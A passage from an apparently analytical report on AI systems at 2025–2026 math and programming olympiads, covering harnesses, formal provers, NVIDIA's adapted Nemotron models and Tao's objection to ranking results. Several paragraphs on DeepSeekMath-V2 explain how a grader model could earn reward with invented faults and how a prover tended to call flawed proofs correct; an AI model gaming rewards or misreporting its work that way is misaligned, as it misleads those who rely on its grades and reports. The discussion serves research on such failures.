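Wei said OpenAI had reached gold through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Brown contrasted the model with earlier systems for Go, Dota and poker, where researchers spent years mastering a single game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work".

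Brown also wrote that over several months OpenAI had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data, which it would use in future models as well. A model trained this way can still be general, since a developer can improve a general model's mathematics just as it can improve its French. But this training means the gold medal wasn't simply a by-product of training on other things.

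Tworek said that the same reinforcement-learning system had also produced ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the model that came second in AtCoder's heuristic final that month. This is evidence that the method is general, because it worked in three very different settings. The resulting models could still be specialized to different degrees, because each may have had its own data, and ChatGPT agent ran on an earlier version with an older base model.

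Some readers took the strange English of OpenAI's proofs as a sign that the model was narrower than OpenAI claimed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, joked that the company had applied reinforcement learning to it "to within an inch of its life". Epoch AI thought the style probably didn't matter, since the logic was easy to recognize and the phrasing resembled a raw chain of thought. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, made the stronger objection that people were assuming the model was far more general than AlphaProof without having seen direct evidence. Settling this would have required testing the same model on other kinds of work, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in July 2025.

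Google was more open about its preparations. Besides the extra training, it gave Gemini a curated set of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions, much as students study old solutions and learn tips from their coaches. The winning version of Deep Think was therefore an adapted model, while OpenAI's was a general model if its developers' account is right. The adaptation was much lighter than AlphaProof's. Gemini used no formal language or separate geometry engine, and Google planned to offer a version of the model to mathematicians and then to paying subscribers. Google published no score for the same model without the solutions and hints, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would still have won gold.

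### Public models, with and without a harness

Models that the public could use did much worse on the same problems. MathArena, a project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and Sofia University's INSAIT institute, tests models on new contests soon after they take place. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) explain in *MathArena* that experts write a marking scheme modeled on the contest's own, and two judges independently score each anonymous proof. Each model had four tries at each problem, and the researchers averaged the scores.

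For each of those tries, the model wrote 32 proofs and compared them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human judges. Even so, the top score in July was 13 points out of 42, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, below the 19 required for bronze. The Decoder reports that the judges found logical errors, unfinished arguments and invented theorems. GPT-5, which came out after the contest, later scored 16 points, or 38.1%.

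Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, argue that the same public models could already solve these problems with a better harness. In their pipeline, the model first writes a proof, with instructions to value rigor over a final answer and to report partial results if it cannot finish. It then reviews and improves its draft. Next, a different prompt instructs the model to act as a strict IMO grader, checking every step and listing the faults without correcting them.

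The grader's prompt distinguishes critical errors from gaps in justification. For example, concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D is a critical error, because 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 is not greater than 4 − 0. A gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. The model uses the grader's list of faults to revise the proof, or rewrites it more clearly if it disagrees with a complaint, and then resubmits it. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious faults keep appearing.

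Repeated checks help because the grader sometimes misses an error. If each check had a 30% chance of missing an error, five independent checks would all miss it about one time in 400. The real rate must be higher, since the same model does every check and will miss some errors every time.

The harness also gives the model more time to think. Gemini 2.5 Pro can think for at most 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments) per request, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on the first draft. The limit resets at each later step, so their results reflect the benefits of both checking and more computation.

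Huang and Yang report that with this harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems correctly. The evidence for these scores is weaker than for the two companies' results. Nobody had independently verified the original claim for Gemini when Epoch AI wrote about it in August 2025. In the first version, Huang and Yang also gave the model hints, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. The general prompts they published in October contain no such hints.

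The 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, provides a better test of the harness because an outside group, MathArena, ran the comparison on problems the harness's designers could not have seen. The contest was held after Huang and Yang had released their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the harness, which would have placed third among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed 92nd. The results are good evidence that a public general model could write far better proofs than its first attempts suggested, and that a modest purpose-built procedure was enough to get them.

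### The formal systems

Two specialized systems attempted the same six problems in Lean. Unlike the earlier AlphaProof, both use a language model that reasons at length before it writes formal code.

*Seed-Prover* (ByteDance Seed AI4Math team, 2025) describes a model that writes a whole Lean proof at once instead of choosing one tactic at a time. It first states and proves lemmas, smaller results that the main proof can use. Lean checks each lemma separately, so a failed attempt can still leave some proven facts for the next one. For the hardest problems, the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures, for example that an unknown function in the problem always increases or that it repeats. It tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, collects several thousand proven facts over multiple days, and passes a few hundred of the best to a final attempt.

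ByteDance took part by invitation, and human experts translated the problems into Lean. A separate engine, Seed-Geometry, solved the geometry problem in two seconds. Seed-Prover had solved three more by the IMO's July 18 deadline, for a total of four out of six. It finished Problem 1, the easiest for students, after the deadline. The paper's headline figure of five out of six includes this late proof.

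*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) reports machine-checked proofs of Problems 1 to 5. The system drafts a proof in prose, divides it into lemmas, translates these into Lean and searches for a proof of each, step by step, much as AlphaProof did. If it cannot prove some lemmas, it revises the plan and keeps the ones it has proved. It also retrains its model on its own attempts at the problem. The largest model in the system had more than 200 billion parameters, and a separate program again handled geometry. People translated the problem statements into Lean but did none of the later formalization. Harmonic does not give a time limit.

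Aristotle's work on Problem 4, which concerns an infinite sequence of whole numbers, shows why a formal check is useful. One of its prose drafts noted that the sequence decreased at one point, then treated it as decreasing forever. A human grader might miss this error because "decreasing sequence" can describe both cases. Lean requires a proof to state exactly which case applies, and Aristotle fixed the argument while formalizing it.

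Both formal systems are specialized, but they now relied partly on the skills of general language models. Aristotle plans in prose, and ByteDance used its general reasoning model, Seed1.6-Thinking, to propose answers to problems that required one. Better general models therefore also improved the specialized systems competing with them.

### Terence Tao's objection

The entries had the same six problems and little else in common:

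| Entry | Result | Time | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | 35 points | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Three former medalists |
| Gemini Deep Think | 35 points | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in MathArena's test | 13 points | Not stated | Two judges per proof |
| Huang and Yang's harness | 5 of 6 solved, with each of three models | Not stated | No independent check by August 2025 |
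| Seed-Prover with Seed-Geometry | 4 of 6 by the deadline, a fifth later | Up to several days | Lean and a geometry engine |
| Aristotle | 5 of 6 solved | Not stated | Lean and a geometry engine |

Tao argued that nobody should rank results like these. He asked his readers to imagine a team of six students whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give them days for each question, rewrite the questions in an easier form, let all six work together on the same problem, or submit only the best of their six answers. If all the answers are bad, the leader might withdraw the team without revealing that it had taken part. The students still do all the mathematics, but a team that could not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these.

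Most of these changes correspond to something in the table. Seed-Prover had days to work on the problems, and experts rewrote the questions for both formal systems. Gemini's use of parallel lines of thought resembles students working together, and MathArena used a tournament to pick the best of 32 answers. Tao said he was not singling out any one result. He declined to comment on any self-reported score if the company had not disclosed its method before the contest.

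*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* replies that the objection matters mainly for comparing models with each other. Almost any high school student would still score zero with most of these advantages, so a machine's score of 35 is remarkable whatever the exact rules. The post adds that AI systems can work in parallel in ordinary use too, so there is no reason to forbid it in a test. I agree about what the models can do, but Tao had in mind comparisons like the one between general and specialized models.

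Some comparisons are still valid because one system did at least as well as another under conditions known to be harder. Gemini, a general model, solved one more problem than Seed-Prover had by its deadline, in less time and without anyone translating the questions, though it may have used far more computation. Gemini can also be compared with Google's own 2024 systems, which scored 28 points. Its extra seven points mean little because the problems were different, but it didn't need the human translators or days of computing that the earlier systems did.

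MathArena's test of the harness on the university contest is also still partly valid, because the model and the problems were the same with and without the harness. The harness must therefore account for most of the difference, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the checking and how much from the extra computation.

Tao's objection rules out ranking OpenAI against Google, because their equal scores may reflect very different amounts of computation and selection. It also rules out a fair comparison with the students. It leaves open whether the general models outperformed Aristotle, which solved the same five problems and produced computer-checked proofs, but needed translated statements and an unknown amount of time.

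In July 2025, general models caught up with specialized systems, though they solved no problem that the best specialized systems could not. They did so without needing a formal language or a geometry engine. Harmonic's result suggests that specialized systems could still compete, since a company much smaller than Google or OpenAI matched their scores with one.

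## Programming contests from mid-2025 to late 2026

In July 2025, Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, narrowly beat an OpenAI model to win AtCoder's heuristic final in Tokyo. Language models reached gold level in mathematics the same month. A year later, an OpenAI system beat every finalist in both of AtCoder's divisions, and in August 2026 an NVIDIA system outscored the best student at the IOI.

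As far as their developers have disclosed, all of these entries were built from general language models, unlike the first AlphaCode, which was a specialized system. The contests therefore mainly test how much contest-specific training and machinery still add to a general model.

### OpenAI at AtCoder and the IOI in 2025

OpenAI's model worked on AtCoder's single optimization problem for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of that time, but the finalist Psyho overtook it near the end. He finished with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5% by the figures in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). Each heuristic problem has its own scoring formula, so that percentage is hard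 to compare with margins in other contests.

It is unclear whether this entry was a general or an adapted model. OpenAI, listed as a sponsor on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* page, did not name the model. GovTech calls it a custom model, and heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes it as "specially adapted". Jerry Tworek's statement that it came from the same reinforcement-learning system as OpenAI's IMO model doesn't show which it was, because a company can apply a general training method to one contest's problems.

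OpenAI was clearer about its entry at that year's IOI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that the company entered an ensemble of general models, none custom-trained for the contest, in the online track, under the same time and submission limits as the students. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said that the system ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The core model had already reached gold at the IMO, according to The Decoder, and a light harness chose which answers to submit.

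By OpenAI's account, this was a general model that had just written olympiad proofs and could also write olympiad programs. But Samadi and colleagues point out that the company didn't disclose its selection method or its computing budget. Even a light harness can run a very large number of attempts.

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

The ICPC finals took place in Baku on September 4, 2025, with 139 university teams and twelve problems. OpenAI's system solved all twelve. The best human team solved eleven, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, which was enough for gold.

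OpenAI's system and Google's Gemini ran separately from the human teams, though under ICPC rules and supervision, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF as the students and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Gemini competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. The ICPC accepted Gemini's programs as complete and correct but did not examine the system that wrote them, according to Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. Both companies also sponsor the ICPC, according to Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*. I doubt this affected the scores, since a program either passes the hidden tests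 or fails them.

OpenAI used two general reasoning models and said it had trained neither for the ICPC. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an unreleased experimental model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Eleven of the accepted programs came from GPT-5. The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission. The eight earlier rejections added only penalty time, which did not matter because the two models together solved more problems than any team.

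OpenAI's engineers wrote the rules that o1-ioi used to choose among programs, whereas at the ICPC a general model made the choice. OpenAI did not publish a score for GPT-5 choosing its own submissions, so it is unclear how many of its eleven correct programs GPT-5 would have selected.

Gemini solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time of 677 minutes would have put it second among the university teams. In Google's procedure, several copies of Gemini each propose a solution, run code and tests in a terminal, and revise their work based on all the attempts. Google had also trained the model with reinforcement learning on some of the hardest programming problems available. Lin and Cheng don't say whether Google did this for the contest or as part of Gemini's normal development, so the model could count as either adapted or general.

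Gemini's ten solutions included one to Problem C, which no university team solved. In the problem, liquid flows through a network of ducts into several reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible configurations. The program has to find the one that fills all the reservoirs soonest.

Gemini's solution assigns each reservoir a priority. Once the priorities are fixed, a standard technique called dynamic programming can find the setting with the largest total flow, counting each reservoir's flow in proportion to its priority. A result called the minimax theorem connects this easier problem to the original one. For reservoirs of equal size, it gives

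max over x of (min over i of fᵢ(x)) = min over w of (max over x of Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)),

where x is a setting of the ducts, fᵢ(x) is the flow into reservoir i, and the priorities wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. The left side is the original problem. The right side asks for the priorities that make the best weighted flow as small as possible.

Suppose a pipe delivers one liter a minute and can divide it between two reservoirs. The best plan is to send half a liter to each. If the reservoirs have priorities w and 1 − w, sending everything to the one with the higher priority gives the best weighted flow, which is the larger of w and 1 − w. This is smallest when w is ½, where it equals ½, the same answer as before.

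The best weighted flow forms a bowl-shaped curve as the priorities vary, so a program can find the lowest point by comparing two points and discarding the part of the range that cannot contain it. Gemini nested several of these searches to handle several priorities. These are all textbook techniques. The hard part was working out that they applied to a problem about ducts, which Gemini did within the first half hour.

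The ICPC has scheduled the next World Finals for November 15–20, 2026, in Dubai, so there are no AI results from them yet.

### An open model and a purpose-built harness

After OpenAI reported its result at the 2025 IOI, Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to reach gold level with a method that anyone could inspect. They used gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI with open weights, which anyone can download and run. They did not train it further. By our definitions, the model and its harness, GenCluster, together still count as an adapted model, because GenCluster follows a procedure designed for the IOI.

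GenCluster treats each subtask as a separate problem and has the model write 5,000 programs for it. Like o1-ioi's harness, it groups programs that give identical outputs on generated test inputs. It then ranks the groups by their wins in a tournament. The program the model produced after its longest reasoning represents each group in ten matches against randomly chosen groups, and the model picks the better program in each match. GenCluster submits programs from the top-ranked groups, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest.

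Within the IOI's limit on submissions, GenCluster scored 446.75, about eight points above the gold threshold. Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs per subtask:

| How the harness chose submissions | Points |
|---|---|
| Programs with the longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs agreed most with the majority | 314.22 |
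| Tournament, with a random program representing each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoned program representing each group | 446.75 |

Two older rules for choosing submissions did badly here. AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest groups of programs was no better than choosing at random, probably because correct programs were too rare on the hard subtasks to form the largest groups. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, a rule similar to the one OpenAI used for o3, did worse than chance with gpt-oss-120b. The rule's success with o3 now seems less likely to generalize, since it may depend on the model or on the number of programs available.

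GenCluster's tournament added over 100 points, and it consists of little more than asking a general model which of two programs is better. A developer could use the same step to choose between two proofs or two essays. The parts of GenCluster specific to the IOI are the splitting into subtasks and the order of submission, and Samadi and colleagues did not measure how much these added to the score.

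Writing more programs raised the score too. The harness scored 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask and 114 points more with 5,000. Gold also required a strong enough base model. Samadi and colleagues tested three other open models, and none would have reached gold with 5,000 programs per subtask, even with no limit on submissions.

### AtCoder 2026

Purpose-built harnesses also did well in heuristic contests. An agent built for optimization problems by Sakana AI, a Japanese company, placed 21st among about 1,000 people in an AtCoder contest in May 2025. In a later four-hour contest, the agent used several companies' leading models and came first against 804 people. Sakana AI said the agent found a better algorithm than the one the organizers had in mind. The contest was open, unlike the final for the year's twelve best competitors.

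OpenAI's system won the 2026 heuristic final, although the organizers had picked a problem they expected to favor humans. Psyho said it had "completely demolished human competitors", according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but said this was hard to estimate.

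The algorithm final was the next day. Understanding AI writes that OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in this division in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300, which corresponds to solving problems A, B and D. None of the twelve human finalists solved C or E.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that in the seven-hour final, the system solved A, B and C quickly but had failed several times on D and E by the two-hour mark, when no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Psyho commented that AI used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere, but that this was no longer true. The final was a good test of this because, by his description, AtCoder's algorithm problems are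 very hard to think through but fairly easy to program.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness for using more computation during the contest. It had no internet access. He said it had typically solved every problem in earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour, but problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He also said that six months earlier, OpenAI could not have solved most of the 2026 problems.

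If Minaiev's description is right, a general model beat some of the world's best contest programmers with hardly any contest-specific tooling. That would be stronger evidence than a medal at a student olympiad. But "small" may refer to the harness's code rather than the computation it used, and OpenAI disclosed neither the hardware nor the number of attempts. Minaiev was also describing the algorithm final, so his description may not apply to the system that won the heuristic final.

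### How NVIDIA adapted two general models

OpenAI and Google disclosed too little about their entries for anyone to tell how much contest training had helped. Ficek and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, published measurements of its effect in September 2026. They adapted two of NVIDIA's general models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Nemotron-3-Ultra, into versions called Nano-CC and Ultra-CC. Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, while Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion.

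The 22,000 training problems came from programming websites and from 16 families of contests held over two decades. An automated pipeline collected each problem's statement, tests and reference solutions. The researchers kept a problem only if correct programs passed its tests and incorrect ones failed. They also removed every problem that came from a contest they planned to use for evaluation.

Nano and Ultra were trained mostly to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That model solved the problems and wrote out its reasoning, producing 1.2 million examples for Nano and 477,642 for Ultra. In *supervised fine-tuning*, Nano and Ultra learned to predict each successive token of these examples, just as they had first learned to predict ordinary text. Some examples showed DeepSeek's model improving a program it had already written, which prepared Nano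 and Ultra to revise their own work. Only Nano went on to reinforcement learning, which would have cost too much for Ultra.

On the 2025 IOI, imitating a general model that was already good at contests raised Nano's average single-attempt score from 130 to 280 points out of 600, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 291. Ficek and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without imitation, but Nano gained only about 19 points after 30 steps. They attribute the difference to the strength of the teacher model, and I think they are right.

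Ultra gained much less. Its single-attempt score went from 273 to 304, and even that gain may not all come from the contest examples, because Ultra-CC started from a different version of Ultra, one that NVIDIA had used to teach reasoning to the released model. The table gives the percentage of available points at the IOI, and of problems solved at the ICPC and in LiveCodeBench Pro, for one attempt by each model:

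| Model | Kind | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano-CC | Adapted | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra-CC | Adapted | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 56.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

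The best argument for specialized training here is efficiency. Nano-CC roughly matched the unadapted Ultra, which uses about eighteen times as many parameters per token. Both adapted models also beat their teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro, so a student model can outperform the teacher it imitates.

But GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat both adapted models on all three tests. Anyone who wanted the best single attempt and was willing to pay to run a larger model would have done better using GLM-5.2 than adapting Ultra. It is unclear how general GLM-5.2's training was. It may have included a great many contest problems, but Ficek and colleagues don't say how many.

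### Five rounds of submission and correction

NVIDIA's GenCorrect harness added more points than the training did. Over its five rounds, Nano-CC rose from 291 to 468 points and Ultra-CC from 304 to 502, so both finished above the gold threshold.

To choose each round's ten submissions, the harness starts with the program that looks most complete, then repeatedly adds the one least like any it has already picked. In symbols, it chooses the program c for which

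min over z of (1 − sim(c, z))

is largest, where z ranges over the programs already chosen and sim measures how much of their text two programs share. If 150 of a round's 200 programs were near-copies of one idea, ten random choices would include seven or eight copies. This rule quickly moves on to other ideas. Every remaining program then joins the pick it most resembles, and the harness submits the most complete-looking program from each of the ten groups. It doesn't run the programs on test inputs.

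The harness also records the best score so far on each subtask. Suppose a task has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points, and the first round produces one program that solves only the first subtask and another that solves only the second. In the next round, the harness gives the model several earlier programs with their scores and tells it to choose one unsolved subtask to work on, here the 50-point one. The model may borrow from the earlier programs or ignore them.

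Ultra-CC gained more from this feedback than Nano-CC, going from 17 points behind after the first round to 34 ahead after the fifth. At the ICPC, where the judges only accept or reject a program, both models stopped improving after two or three rounds. Nano-CC's average rose from 8.6 problems solved to 9.4, and Ultra-CC's from 9.0 to 9.6. Nine were enough for gold. Much of GenCorrect's value therefore comes from the IOI's more detailed feedback.

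It is also simpler than o1-ioi's harness or GenCluster because it gives the model the whole task instead of splitting it into subtasks. This approach generates far fewer programs, at most 1,000 per task over five rounds, compared with GenCluster's 5,000 per subtask.

### The live run at the 2026 Olympiad

Ficek and colleagues then prepared a version of Ultra-CC for the 2026 IOI, held in Tashkent in August, and used the 2025 problems to decide what to change.

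Their most effective change was replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GLM-5.2 as Ultra's teacher. This raised Ultra's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4%, a gain of 52 points out of 600. The first Ultra-CC had scored 31 points higher than the unadapted model. Ultra still trailed GLM-5.2, which scored 66.0%.

They then gave up most of that gain for speed. Storing the model's parameters less precisely, together with other changes to how it ran, made it 3.7 times as fast but reduced its score to 52.8%. They judged that making many slightly worse attempts in five hours would work better than making fewer good ones.

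The last change was to the fifth round of GenCorrect, where the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200. The harness ran them all on generated test inputs, as GenCluster does. The model also wrote a scoring script that ranked the programs by the task's subtask criteria, and the harness submitted the top ten.

The system ran during the contest, before the problems were public, without internet access and under the same time and submission limits as the students. It scored 535.4 points. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that the best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

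The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so the only account of its conditions is NVIDIA's. But the run avoids the main weakness of o3's result on the 2024 problems, since nobody could have adjusted the method after seeing the tasks. NVIDIA plans to release the model and the code for running it, though it can't release all the training data because others own some of it.

It used up to 760 processors at once, which could have run for a combined 7,600 hours over the contest's two sessions. If its answers were about as long as those it gave to the 2025 problems, it wrote roughly 900 million tokens to solve six tasks.

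After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard GenCorrect procedure five times on the same problems. The runs scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with a mean of 521.72. The contest-specific procedure had scored about 14 points above that mean but below the best run. A single result within that range isn't enough to tell whether the larger final round helped. The standard procedure also beat Xu on average, though its worst run was about three points below his score.

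This comparison tests only the procedure, because both versions used an Ultra model already trained on contest problems. Ficek and colleagues report no run of the unadapted Ultra with GenCorrect. If it had also scored close to 500, the contest training would have added little once the harness was in place. That is possible, since 200 attempts and a grader's feedback can make up for a low success rate per attempt. But a model also needs some chance of finding the right idea, and training may have increased that chance.

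Ficek and colleagues also did not report GLM-5.2's score with GenCorrect. On the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 averaged about 396 points with one attempt, while the faster version of Ultra-CC averaged about 317, so I expect GLM-5.2 would have done at least as well in the same harness with the same number of programs. It might have produced fewer programs in the five-hour session if it ran more slowly. Its answers were about as long as Ultra-CC's, but Ficek and colleagues don't report its speed on their hardware.

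## Olympiad mathematics from late 2025 to late 2026

When OpenAI and Google reported gold-level proofs in July 2025, neither company explained how it had graded proofs during training. Four months later, DeepSeek published a full method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It trained a language model to grade proofs written in prose, then used the grades to reward a model for writing them. NVIDIA entered the 2026 IMO with a system trained partly in this way, and two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores at the same contest.

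### Training on prose proofs

DeepSeek started with 17,503 problems from the olympiad website Art of Problem Solving. One of its general models wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw received 0. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a grader, which writes a critique of a proof and ends with a score. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's reward is

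1 − |s′ − s|.

A grader could earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by a number that might be zero, so the expert gives it 0. If the grader misses this error but marks a correct step as wrong and also gives the proof 0, it receives the full reward. A prover that acted on this criticism would rewrite the correct step and leave the real error in place.

To prevent this, experts also scored the grader's critiques, and DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether each reported fault exists and justifies the grade. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward for accuracy by the quality of its critique, so a correct score backed by an invented fault receives little or no reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model produced those quality figures, and DeepSeek had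 rewarded the grader during training for doing well on the same measure.

DeepSeek next trained the prover. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × Q.

P is the grader's score for the proof. A measures how close the prover's own score is to the grader's, using the same formula as before, and Q is the quality of the prover's self-critique. If Q is 1, the rewards are:

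| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that reports that its proof is wrong gets a reward of 0.24, while one that presents the same proof as correct gets nothing. The prover gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers. Alexander Wei had said that OpenAI's model "knew" it had no solution to Problem 6 in 2025. A reward like this could teach a model to recognize its failures, but OpenAI didn't say whether it used one.

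As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find, so DeepSeek automated the labeling of new proofs. The grader writes many independent critiques of each proof, and the second check examines every fault they report. If the second check confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof receives a score of 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

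The second rule is dangerous because if every critique misses the same kind of error, the procedure labels the proof correct and the grader learns to accept more proofs like it. Writing more critiques helps only with errors that the grader catches at least some of the time. AlphaProof didn't have this problem, because Lean checked every step.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is an adapted model, a general model that DeepSeek trained further on proofs. For hard contest problems, it writes 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revises the best proofs. It repeats this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. It solved the same five problems of the 2025 IMO as OpenAI's and Google's models. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. Mathematical experts marked these proofs after the contests, outside the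 official grading.

### NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 Olympiad

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained two new versions of Nemotron-3-Ultra, the general model it also adapted for programming contests. NVIDIA trained one to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another general model, using 414,890 examples based on about 15,800 problems. More than half of the examples showed how to grade a proof, and most of the rest showed how to write or revise one. NVIDIA trained the other version with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems, using a reward like DeepSeek's but without the self-assessment.

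At the contest, these two versions and the unchanged model together wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Eight prompts steered them toward different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for counterexamples. Each trained version then judged every proof eight times, and the harness accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. If no proof passed, the models used the critiques to revise up to 16 of the best ones, for at most eight rounds. A separate stage with 48 judgments per proof selected the proofs to submit.

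The system scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold threshold. According to Moshkov and colleagues, official IMO graders marked all its proofs. Four received full marks, and Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each for partial progress. Without those two points, it would have scored 28 and missed gold by one point, as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 did in 2024.

NVIDIA has released the trained models, training data, code and submitted proofs. It also published the computing budget, which OpenAI and Google did not do in 2025. The run used about 4,800 processor-hours and generated 2.3 billion tokens. The system finished all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes and found nothing better in the remaining hours of the sessions. The researchers let it continue on Problem 6, and after nearly eight and a half hours it found a better partial solution, which independent mathematicians unofficially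 gave 4 points.

### An error the graders shared

During the contest, NVIDIA's grading models put the system's total at roughly 32 points. Afterwards, a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 marked the proofs and arrived at about the same total. The official graders gave 30. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave too much credit to proofs that earned only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models miss the same kinds of errors, since random mistakes by NVIDIA's graders would not have reappeared in the jury's marks.

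The error was small, and NVIDIA's harness had not accepted either proof as complete. IMO graders follow a marking scheme that specifies how much each piece of progress is worth, and neither set of models had one. The models may have understood the proofs and only graded more generously than the scheme, which would be less worrying, but two proofs are too few to tell.

NVIDIA's tests before the contest included a more serious mistake. The harness accepted proofs for 25 of 30 practice problems, and the outside jury gave 23 of these full marks. One of the other two proofs wrongly assumed that rearranging the columns of a grid made no difference, and a counterexample refuted its final answer. All three versions of Nemotron had given this proof full marks in all eight of their judgments, but the jury caught the error and gave it 0. This shows that models from other companies can at least sometimes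 find a mistake that related models all miss.

The researchers measured the error rates of different grading panels on 300 proofs, treating the jury's verdict as correct. The unchanged model accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs. The panel used at the contest accepted only 1.1%, but it also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. NVIDIA preferred this trade-off because a rejected correct proof stays in the pool and can still improve, while an accepted wrong proof ends the search.

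These rates suggest why a model grader is more useful for a prover that is already good. If only 100 of 100,000 proofs were correct, a grader with the panel's error rates would accept about 19 correct proofs and 1,100 wrong ones. If half were correct, about 94% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. The rates would differ in practice, since the researchers chose many difficult cases for the test. With Lean as its grader, AlphaProof could start from problems it almost never solved, whereas NVIDIA's reinforcement learning used only problems Nemotron had solved in one to three of four attempts.

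### How much the extra training added

NVIDIA's programming researchers did not report how the unadapted Nemotron performed in their harness, so the value of contest training there was unclear. For mathematics, the comparison exists. Moshkov and colleagues ran each version of Nemotron alone on the 30 practice problems, using it to write, grade and revise the proofs, and the jury marked the results out of 210:

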